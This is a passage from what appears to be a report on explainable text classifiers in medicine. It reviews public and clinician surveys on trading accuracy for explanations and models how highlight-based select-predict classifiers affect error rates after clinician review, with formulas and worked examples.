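- **System B**, a random forest, is as accurate as human experts. People know which variables matter to it but not how they matter.
- **System C**, a deep learning system, is more accurate than human experts but gives no explanation.

The organisers chose accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, whether or not real systems perform that way. The jurors voted on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice decision involving the risk of reoffending. The table combines the votes of both juries.

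| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: no explanation, most accurate | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors argued that accuracy saves lives and avoids wasting kidneys. One had learned from the evidence that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Another compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came up in. The few who preferred System B thought some explanation could help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney.

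Jurors saw more use for an explanation in the other two scenarios, recruitment and criminal justice. A rejected applicant could learn what to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. Jurors also doubted that the most accurate recruitment system would be much better, because there may be no single best person for a job. One juror considered accuracy less important in criminal justice because the data are subjective.

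Votes for System C don't show how much accuracy the jurors would have given up for an explanation. System A was worse than a human expert and System C was better, so the difference in accuracy between them was large, whereas a select-predict classifier may lose only a point or two. System B is the closest to such a classifier, because a highlight also shows what went into the prediction but not how the predictor used it. System B received 7 of the 72 medical votes, but it too was noticeably less accurate than System C.

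The 36 votes are also not independent, because the jurors spent days discussing the question together. In the recruitment scenario, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. The witnesses may have influenced the results too. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from applicants or offenders.

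### Rating explanation and trading it away

A larger set of studies shows that people can value explanation and still give it up for accuracy. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies and defined an AI system as explainable if people can explain its decisions in non-technical terms.

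In the first study, 170 people in the US read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important an explanation was even if the AI "performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5, and ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. The median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Two studies with representative samples from the US and the UK found similar averages, 3.70 and 3.68.

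The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI was allocating, such as vaccines or jobs. High stakes raised the average importance rating for explanation by 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. In another study, 261 people rated the importance of explanation for systems with accuracies between 60% and 90%. They rated it slightly less important for the more accurate systems, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

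None of these questions involved a trade-off, but in the last two studies people moved a slider between a "completely accurate" system that explained nothing and a "completely explainable" system that was not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, both in a study of 112 people and in a representative US sample of 1,344. High stakes and scarce resources, which had made people want an explanation more, also made them lean further towards accuracy. These shifts towards accuracy were extremely small in the larger sample.

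The average preference for accuracy was small compared with how much the answers varied. In the larger sample, the mean was 0.32 points on the accuracy side of the midpoint, and the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 1.4, so many answers were probably on the explanation side.

Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. The slider probably had a similar effect because one end represented a system that is not at all accurate, which few people would want even with good explanations. People who moved the slider away from that end may still have been willing to accept a small loss in accuracy.

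High stakes alone can't explain the juries' votes. Wrong decisions about offenders can have serious consequences, but only 8 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for these decisions. The slider studies didn't include parole or any other criminal justice decision, so they can't show whether a larger sample would have made the same exception.

### Weights inferred from many choices

A conjoint survey estimates how much people value each feature of a product without asking them directly. Respondents repeatedly choose between options that combine several features, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate a number, called a part-worth, for each level of each feature. The estimated value of an option is the sum of its part-worths.

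*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) used this method with 1,027 adults in Denmark. In each of 12 tasks, respondents chose one of three hospital AI systems or none. The systems differed in six features, including explanation, performance, and whether the physician or the system was responsible for the decision. The table shows the part-worths for explanation and performance.

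| Feature | Level | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision | 1.106 |
| Explanation | Less explainable than a physician's decision | −0.270 |
| Explanation | None | −0.836 |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician | 0.267 |
| Performance | Somewhat better than a physician | 0.052 |
| Performance | As good as a physician | −0.319 |

A system that is significantly better than a physician but explains nothing scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569 on these two features. One that is as good and as explainable as a physician scores −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787. If the other features are the same, the average respondent would prefer the explainable system, while the jurors chose the opposite in the stroke and kidney cases.

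A partial explanation was worth much less. Going from no explanation to one that falls short of a physician's added 0.566, almost the same as going from physician-level performance to significantly better (0.586). A highlight is probably closer to this partial explanation, since it doesn't give the reasoning that a physician could, so the Danish preference for explanation over performance may not extend to highlights.

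Ploug and colleagues summarise the results as shares of total importance: 46.8% for responsibility, 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for testing the system for discrimination and 6.6% for performance. These shares match each feature's highest part-worth divided by the sum of the six highest. The more common calculation uses the distance between a feature's best and worst levels:

importance = (best part-worth − worst part-worth) / sum of these distances over all features

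This gives 24.6% for explanation and 7.4% for performance, so the ranking stays the same. In both calculations, a feature's importance depends on which levels Ploug and colleagues included. The survey included no system that performed worse than a physician, because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce one. They acknowledge that including such systems would probably have given performance more weight. The 6.6% therefore measures how much people care about improving on a physician, and is weak evidence of how they would react to a system that makes more errors than a physician.

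Performance mattered more to younger respondents, those in cities and those with more education. The weight they gave to explanation did not vary significantly with any characteristic in the survey.

Respondents cared most about keeping the physician responsible for the decision. Other surveys also suggest that the physician's role affects people's attitudes. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Hekler and Buettner (2026) cite a survey of 11,004 US adults in which 60% would be uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment. But in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62% of 12,652 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to assist with diagnosis. "Relying on" suggests a smaller role for the physician than "assist", though the samples and questions also differ in other ways.

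### Why juries and surveys may disagree

Hekler and Buettner contrast the juries with a German-language conjoint survey on diagnosing skin cancer, which Hekler helped to conduct. The 178 patients surveyed gave explainability 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% to 16.0%. The 115 dermatologists gave more weight to accuracy (about 33%) than to explainability (about 20%).

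Unlike the Danish survey, this one included systems that were worse than the average dermatologist, so a lack of poor systems can't explain the patients' preference. Taken at face value, the weights imply that an average patient would prefer a system with the best explanation and the worst accuracy to one with the worst explanation and the best accuracy. In the medical scenarios, almost all the jurors chose accuracy over explanation.

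Part of the difference may come from how the survey defined poor explainability. At the lowest level, the AI did not explain individual decisions, and a clinical trial had failed to show that it used biologically relevant structures. The next level also had no individual explanations, but the trial had shown that the AI used relevant structures. A patient might reject the lowest level because the system seems unreliable, even if they don't want an explanation of their own diagnosis. The weight given to explainability therefore includes some concern about whether the system works properly.

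About 37% of patients consistently ruled out systems that didn't explain individual decisions, which could also raise the weight on explanation. The model assigns explanation a high weight for anyone who rejects every such system, however accurate. Jurors had no equivalent option because they had to choose one of the three systems.

Deliberation may have pushed the jurors in the other direction. They heard from witnesses for several days and discussed what an incorrect diagnosis would mean for a patient, while a survey respondent sees only a short description and a list of features. The jurors also knew they had to choose between accuracy and explanation, because each of the three systems that offered more of one offered less of the other. In a conjoint survey, the features vary independently, so a respondent may often see an option that is better on both.

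Conjoint studies can favour performance over explanation, though. Ploug and colleagues cite one in which industry experts chose between systems for maintaining aircraft turbines. Performance had 61% of the weight in their choices and explainability 20%. The dermatologists' answers favoured performance too, so the results also depend on who is choosing and for what purpose.

None of these explanations is certain, because the juries and surveys involved different people, countries and medical decisions. Hekler and Buettner conclude that patients' preferences depend heavily on context. Researchers could test how much the method affects the results by randomly assigning people from one population to a jury or a conjoint survey about the same systems.

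In a survey on mental health care, Hekler and Buettner report that 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an AI system that was more than 98% accurate but unexplainable. At 90% accuracy, 76.6% were uncomfortable. They take this as evidence that patients prioritise explanation even if it reduces accuracy. But people can be uncomfortable with a system and still prefer it to a less accurate one that explains itself. Accuracy also mattered to participants, since another 19% were uncomfortable when it was about eight points lower.

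### Clinicians

Clinicians' answers also depend on whether the question assumes that the system is accurate. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They included emergency doctors, cardiologists, anaesthetists and general practitioners. Most said they didn't necessarily need to understand how an algorithm reached its conclusion as long as high accuracy was guaranteed.

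The clinicians were willing to do without explanations from a future system whose accuracy they could trust, but few would say the same of the software they already have. They called it "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had been told during their training to ignore it. In an emergency there may also be no time to study an explanation. One doctor, who described being overwhelmed with information, said "I actually want to know less".

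The interviewers also showed the clinicians ECGs on which an algorithm had used colour to show whether the relevant interval between electrical phases of the heartbeat was normal or prolonged. The clinicians generally liked this, though they cared less about whether the underlying method was explainable. One said that highlighting part of the ECG shows that the system has spotted it, which "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". Another worried that highlighting one area would make a doctor neglect the rest.

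The first comment shows why it matters how a system produces its highlights, since clinicians may assume that the system used the marked passage, which is not true of every kind of highlight. Whether highlights help clinicians notice errors or make them trust wrong answers is a separate question from whether clinicians like them.

The study used a small convenience sample, and the interviewers were developing their own ECG algorithm. They defined explainability as being able to understand every step that leads to the output, which is much more than a highlight provides. A clinician who doesn't need that might still want to see the words or signals behind a prediction.

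German physicians gave a seemingly opposite answer about a different kind of AI. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists about a program that predicts what treatment patients would want if they can't say so themselves. More than 70% fully agreed that they want to understand and retrace how the algorithm reaches its conclusion.

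The survey didn't ask them to give up accuracy for explanations, so the result doesn't conflict with the ECG interviews. Explanations may also be more valuable for this task. Doctors can often check an ECG diagnosis with further tests, but they may never find out what an unconscious patient would have wanted. When doctors can't verify a prediction, the reasoning behind it is one of the few things they can examine. Physicians who cared more about explanations tended to be less willing to accept the program, but the correlation was weak (−0.14).

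An earlier survey of 170 physicians, which van der Veer and colleagues discuss, found that 88% preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. The survey also left out any loss of accuracy from choosing explainable AI. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest another reason physicians might value explanations more than the jurors did. Patients already rely on someone else's judgment, while physicians are used to making the decision themselves and may have to justify it to the patient.

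### Arguments for putting accuracy or explanation first

An explanation makes a decision easier to check and challenge, but if it also makes the decision more likely to be wrong, the person affected may be better off without it. Van der Veer and colleagues therefore argue against a law that would entitle people to an explanation in all circumstances. They prefer rules that vary by field, since their jurors wanted different things in medicine and criminal justice.

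Ploug and colleagues give four reasons to value explanations apart from accuracy. Explanations can help patients cope with a life-changing diagnosis, point researchers to unknown causes of disease, help people protect themselves against discrimination or unreasonable risks, and let citizens hold the institutions that use AI to account. Highlighted text provides some of these benefits better than others. It could reveal that a prediction relied on the name of a hospital, for example, but a few words from a report may do little to help a patient cope with the diagnosis.

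Nussberger and colleagues also warn about "intellectual debt", legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for using answers that work before anyone understands why. Their example is an effective drug whose mechanism is unknown. It may cause dangerous side effects when taken with another drug, and doctors can't foresee them. Similarly, AI systems that work well separately might cause harm when one makes the diagnosis and another allocates treatment. But doctors do prescribe drugs with unknown mechanisms when trials show that the benefits outweigh the risks, so the analogy supports careful testing at least as much as it supports explanation.

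Developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues note that relatively simple models can be as accurate as complex ones for some medical decisions. They suggest that developers could also show users the results of a simple and a complex model side by side. Ploug and colleagues see the conflict as a limit of current technology that better designs might remove. Classifiers that predict from highlighted text can also lose almost no accuracy, as on the IMDB dataset, so developers should measure the loss and try to reduce it before asking patients to accept it.

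If some loss of accuracy remains, general arguments can't determine how much is acceptable, as Jacovi and Goldberg's remark about life-saving advice suggests. Explanations could justify one more error in a thousand but not ten more in a hundred.

### What to ask about highlights

Participants in these studies gave their views on explanation in general, which each study defined differently. A highlight gives less than most of these definitions require, so people who support explanation may not support highlights as a form of it.

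The losses also differ in size. A question about "less accurate" systems covers both two extra errors per thousand reviews, as on IMDB, and FRESH's near doubling of errors on SST, though most people would probably respond to these differently.

A conjoint survey could measure the acceptable loss if it gave accuracy as a number and showed respondents real highlights. Let u_h be the value that respondents place on having the highlight, and u_a the value of one percentage point of accuracy. The largest loss that an average respondent would accept is then

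acceptable loss = u_h / u_a

For example, if the highlight adds 0.6 to a system's value and each point of accuracy adds 0.2, the average respondent would give up as many as 3 points of accuracy to have the highlight. The Danish part-worths can't be used to calculate this figure because the survey described performance only in words such as "somewhat better".

The formula gives every point of accuracy the same value. This may be wrong when errors are rare, because losing a point then increases errors by a large proportion. A survey could test several starting accuracies and state the results as errors per hundred or per thousand patients. It should also specify the type of error, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy have very different consequences.

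Respondents would also need a third option, a full-text prediction with a highlight checked afterwards using the predictor. If they choose only between a select-predict classifier and an unexplained model, some may accept extra errors just to get an explanation of any kind. The third option would show how many want the stronger guarantee that the predictor received only the highlighted words, and how much accuracy they would give up for it.

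## When a less accurate classifier with highlights leads to fewer errors in medical use

The classifier people prefer may not be the one that would harm fewer patients. A clinician often reviews a classifier's output before anyone acts on it, so the errors that matter are those that remain after the review. A less accurate classifier can lead to fewer of these errors if its highlights make its mistakes easier to notice.

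### The break-even point

Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term counts the model's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds.

In an invented example, a full-text model with an error rate of 5% gets 50 of 1,000 patients wrong. Reviewers correct 20% of these errors, which removes 10, and overrule 1% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 9.5. The final error rate is 4.95%, almost the same as without review. A select-predict classifier with an error rate of 10% gets 100 patients wrong. If reviewers again overrule 1% of the correct outputs, they add 9 errors. To match the final error rate of 4.95%, they can leave only 40.5 of the 100 errors uncorrected, so c, the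 share of errors they correct, has to be about 60%.

With F for the full-text model and S for the select-predict classifier, and the same w for both, the break-even value is

c_S = 1 − [e_F(1 − c_F) + (e_S − e_F)w] / e_S

When w is close to zero, this depends only on c_F and the relative error increase. If errors double, the share that reviewers leave uncorrected has to halve. Suppose again that reviewers correct 20% of the full-text model's errors. They would need to correct 22% of the select-predict classifier's errors with the 2% increase that Dai and Goebel measured on IMDB, and 58% with FRESH's 90% increase on SST.

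Highlights could also raise w, because a reviewer may overrule a correct prediction if its highlight looks odd. If w rises from 1% to 2% for the select-predict classifier in the example, the break-even value of c rises from 60% to 69%.

Rearranging the formula shows a harder test:

final error rate = w + e(1 − c − w)

If two classifiers have the same c and w, the one with the lower e leaves fewer errors, as long as c and w add up to less than 1. Predict-select-verify also gives the reviewer a highlight, with little or no accuracy loss. If reviewers corrected 60% of errors with either design, the final error rate would be 2.95% for the full-text model with a verified highlight and 4.9% for the select-predict classifier. The select-predict classifier therefore leads to fewer errors only if it helps reviewers more than a verified highlight does. It might, because a verified highlight can omit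 the word that determined the prediction, but only an experiment with both designs could show this.

### Errors with unequal costs

A total error rate can favour the wrong classifier if some errors do more harm than others. Let p be the share of patients who have the disease, m the share of these that the model misses, and a the share of healthy patients for whom it raises a false alarm. If a missed diagnosis costs K_m and a needless test costs K_a, the expected cost per patient is

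p K_m [m(1 − c_m) + (1 − m)w_m] + (1 − p) K_a [a(1 − c_a) + (1 − a)w_a]

Each c and w now applies to one kind of patient. For example, c_m is the share of missed diagnoses that the reviewer catches, and w_m is the share of correct positive results that the reviewer dismisses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers never overrule a correct output. Per 1,000 patients, a full-text model misses 20 diagnoses and raises 30 false alarms, and reviewers correct 20% of both. That leaves 16 missed diagnoses and 24 needless tests. A select-predict classifier also misses 20 diagnoses but raises 80 false alarms, and reviewers correct 40% of both, which leaves 12 missed diagnoses and 48 needless tests. The select-predict classifier leaves 60 errors instead of 40, but it does less harm if a missed diagnosis is more than six times as harmful as a needless test.

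The comparison is fair only if the full-text model uses a suitable threshold. If it called a case positive at a lower probability, it too could miss fewer diagnoses but raise more false alarms. A developer should set both models' thresholds on validation data, using the same relative weights for missed diagnoses and false alarms.

### How often reviewers correct a wrong output

When there are two classes, c is people's accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong and w is their error rate on the cases it got right, so an experiment can measure both directly.

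Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, split their results this way in a study with 1,626 crowdworkers. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. For each review task, they chose 50 reviews, 84% of which the AI classified correctly, close to people's accuracy without help. Everyone who had AI help saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw highlights from LIME.

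On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when shown the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% accurate when the words supporting the prediction were highlighted too. The one-point difference is not significant. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, which lowered w, but less accurate when it was wrong, which lowered c. A less accurate classifier needs explanations that raise c.

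When the AI was wrong about a book review, by contrast, people were about 5 points more accurate with highlights than with its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, without highlights, reduced the error rate from 16% to 11%. They must have corrected at least 31% of the AI's errors, and more if they overruled any correct outputs. Low confidence was a useful sign of error, since 7 of the AI's 8 errors were among the 25 reviews where it was least confident. In a study that compares highlights with a bare prediction, a benefit attributed to highlights may therefore be one that a confidence score would also provide.

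In one version with better highlights, a researcher picked a convincing phrase for each class, and the interface showed both phrases instead of one when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on these uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Reviewers can also add more errors than they correct. Bansal and colleagues list earlier experiments in which people with AI explanations did worse than the AI alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with help, while the AI was 87.0% accurate. Their 25.4% error rate with help implies that they overruled between 14% and 29% of the AI's correct outputs. In a medical experiment on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, AUC was 0.66 for people alone, 0.78 with help and 0.81 for the AI alone. Where w is as high as in the hotel-review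 task, lowering it may prevent more errors than raising c.

Clinicians had similar trouble with biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

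| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased model, explanations raised their accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave them about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, that one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and that the heatmap pointed to signs such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to realise that the model was using the marked bone as a proxy for the patient's age. A text highlight on "84-year-old" might be easier to recognise as a bad reason,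 but the study did not test text.

An experiment with neurosurgeons found an even smaller benefit from explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a gradient-based heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

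In the respiratory study, the standard model's explanations added 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy. If reviewers corrected half of a model's errors and overruled 1% of its correct outputs, each point of accuracy the model lost would add about 0.49 points to the final error rate. Highlights that helped as much as the study's explanations could then make up for a loss of about 3 points, which is less than the 5 points FRESH lost on the trial abstracts. This estimate is rough because the study's explanations were heatmaps on images, which may help clinicians more or less than highlighted words that are provably the predictor's only input.

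Many studies of explanations can't provide a value for c. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, which it lists as a limitation. A gain in accuracy under those conditions shows that people accepted good advice more often, but it doesn't show whether they would have rejected bad advice.

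### Reading a selection instead of the document

Highlights may also save time. In *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021) built Select-And-Rank, a select-predict search system. Its ranker estimates a document's relevance to a query using only the sentences that the selector scored highest.

Leonhardt and colleagues tested whether people can use these selections, using 30 queries that each had one relevant and one irrelevant document. Every document came in four versions, with 5, 10 or 15 selected sentences or the full text. Eighty participants each judged the relevance of 12 documents, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. Accuracy was roughly the same in all four conditions and highest with 15 sentences. Judgements took longer as the text got longer, even though people used their browser's search function more often. Leonhardt and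 colleagues suspect that people were less accurate on full documents because they relied on searching instead of reading.

With about 240 judgements per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. It also measured neither c nor w, because participants judged the documents without any AI output to accept or overrule. It does suggest that a reviewer who reads a selection can work faster without becoming much less accurate, at least on ordinary web pages.

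Saved time reduces errors if clinicians use it to review more outputs. Suppose they can review only a share q of them, chosen at random, and accept the rest unchecked. The final error rate is then

e − q[ec − (1 − e)w]

In another invented example, a full-text model is wrong on 5% of reports. Clinicians who read whole reports correct 60% of the model's errors and overrule 1% of its correct outputs, but they have time to read only a fifth of the reports, so the final error rate is 4.6%. A select-predict classifier is wrong on 6% of reports, but clinicians have time to read every highlight. They correct half of its errors and again overrule 1% of its correct outputs, so the final error rate is 3.9%.

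This advantage can disappear if clinicians instead review the reports on which the full-text model is least confident. If the least confident fifth contains half of the model's errors, reviewing those reports brings the final error rate down to 3.7%. Verified highlights would also save reading time.

A reviewer who reads only the highlight can't see evidence that the selector left out. In one example from Leonhardt and colleagues, the task was to find documents for checking the claim that a commodore ranks above a rear admiral. The selector dropped the only relevant sentence from the article on rear admirals, and the ranker placed the article 23rd. Someone who saw only the selected sentences would have had no reason to move it up. In medicine, the reviewer would then make the same errors as the model in the cases where a second opinion is most needed.

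Highlights can also lower e before any patient is involved. In another experiment, Leonhardt and colleagues added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to every relevant document in the training and test data. The ranker learned to detect the sentence and always put a relevant document first. The selector almost always gave the sentence the highest score, so a developer who read a few highlights would have found the fault. A shortcut that looks like ordinary medical language would be harder to spot, and a selector that covertly encodes the class could hide one completely.

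### Radiology reports on Crohn's disease

In *Comparative analysis of natural language processing methodologies for classifying computed tomography enterography*, Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly measured the accuracy loss for clinical text. They used 1,962 reports on CT scans of the small bowel from Alberta, Canada, half of which showed Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The purpose was to label scans for training an imaging model. Each text had at most 200 words, and the test set had 198 reports.

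Their select-predict classifiers used joint training, with the loss function of Lei and colleagues and Gumbel-Softmax for the selection. The encoder was either a Bi-LSTM, which processes the text in both directions, or a CNN, which processes short runs of neighbouring words. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Words in the highlight | Select-predict | Full text | Accuracy loss |
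|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.6 | 78.9 | 84.8 | 5.9 |
| CNN | 18.2 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 3.7 |
| Bi-LSTM | 12.0 | 72.2 | 85.5 | 13.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 30.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 2.7 |

The loss of 13.3 points comes mostly from failed training runs. In three of the ten runs, the selector passed the classifier less than one word per report on average, and accuracy was close to chance. The other seven runs averaged 81.4% with about 17 words, a loss of 4.1 points. A developer would notice the failed runs on validation data and discard them.

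The smallest loss, 2.7 points, amounts to about five reports. The unpaired 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so the test set is too small to show that 30-word highlights reduce accuracy.

Dai and colleagues also turned the highlights into a list of phrases that reliably indicated one class in the training reports. A simple program counts how many phrases for each class appear in a new report and uses the select-predict classifier to break ties. The next table shows approximate numbers of errors on the 198 test reports, calculated from the published precision and recall.

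| Classifier | Missed Crohn's cases | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, full text | 16.6 | 12.0 | 28.6 |
| Bi-LSTM, 30-word highlight | 16.4 | 17.5 | 33.9 |
| Phrase counting | 12.0 | 26.1 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3, full text | 10.5 | 6.9 | 17.4 |

The 30-word classifier made 19% more errors than the full-text Bi-LSTM, and all of the extra errors were false alarms. If a missed case counted ten times as much as a false alarm, the 30-word classifier's weighted error total would be only about 2% higher. Phrase counting made the most errors of the four classifiers, but its weighted total would be lower than the full-text Bi-LSTM's if a missed case counted more than about three times as much as a false alarm. Lowering the full-text model's threshold might eliminate that difference.

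LLaMA 3.3, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, made fewer errors of both kinds than the classifiers that used phrases or highlights, so before review it does better than they do however the two kinds are weighted. If reviewers correct 20% of the full-text model's errors and overrule 1% of correct outputs with either design, they would have to correct 32% of the 30-word classifier's errors for it to match the Bi-LSTM, and 59% for it to match LLaMA.

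Seeing the basis for an output could help a reviewer catch some of LLaMA's false alarms. In one, the scan showed no thickening of the bowel wall, but LLaMA answered "yes" because the referral note mentioned Crohn's disease. The prompt had told it to count a history of the disease. A radiologist who saw that only words from the referral note were highlighted would know to check the findings. Dai and colleagues leave to future work the task of establishing with clinicians which highlights are acceptable as explanations, so c and w for these reports remain unknown.

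### What to measure before deployment

A hospital can estimate c and w in a pilot in which clinicians review a mix of correct and incorrect outputs. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) has a suitable design. Physicians read 16 written cases with or without the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and the list included the correct diagnosis in eight of the cases. The pilot could also use a check from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), in which clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled. If clinicians follow a recommendation as readily with a scrambled explanation as with a real one, they aren't using the explanation to judge the recommendation.

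The pilot needs many classifier errors to estimate c, the share of errors that clinicians catch. If c is 60%, a sample of 100 errors gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A classifier with a 10% error rate makes about 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. Researchers can save time by including a higher share of errors, but clinicians may become more suspicious when half the outputs are wrong, so c could be lower in routine use.

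A select-predict classifier is worth its accuracy loss if the following hold:

- Clinicians correct at least the break-even share of its errors. The hospital can calculate this share from the error rates of the classifier and of the best full-text model it could run, together with c and w for that model.
- Clinicians do not overrule so many more of its correct outputs that the benefit disappears. The pilot measures this as w.
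- The final error rate is lower than with the full-text model's prediction and confidence, and also lower than with a verified highlight. This takes a separate group of clinicians for each design.
- The missed diagnoses and needless tests that remain after review cost less in total. The hospital should count the two separately and agree on their relative cost before it sees the results.
- If the case for highlights rests on saved time, clinicians do review more outputs. The pilot should record seconds per output and the share of outputs that clinicians can review in a normal shift.
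- If clinicians will read only the highlights, most of the classifier's errors are visible there. An expert can check this by reading the full texts of a sample of errors and counting how often the evidence for the correct class is missing from the highlight.
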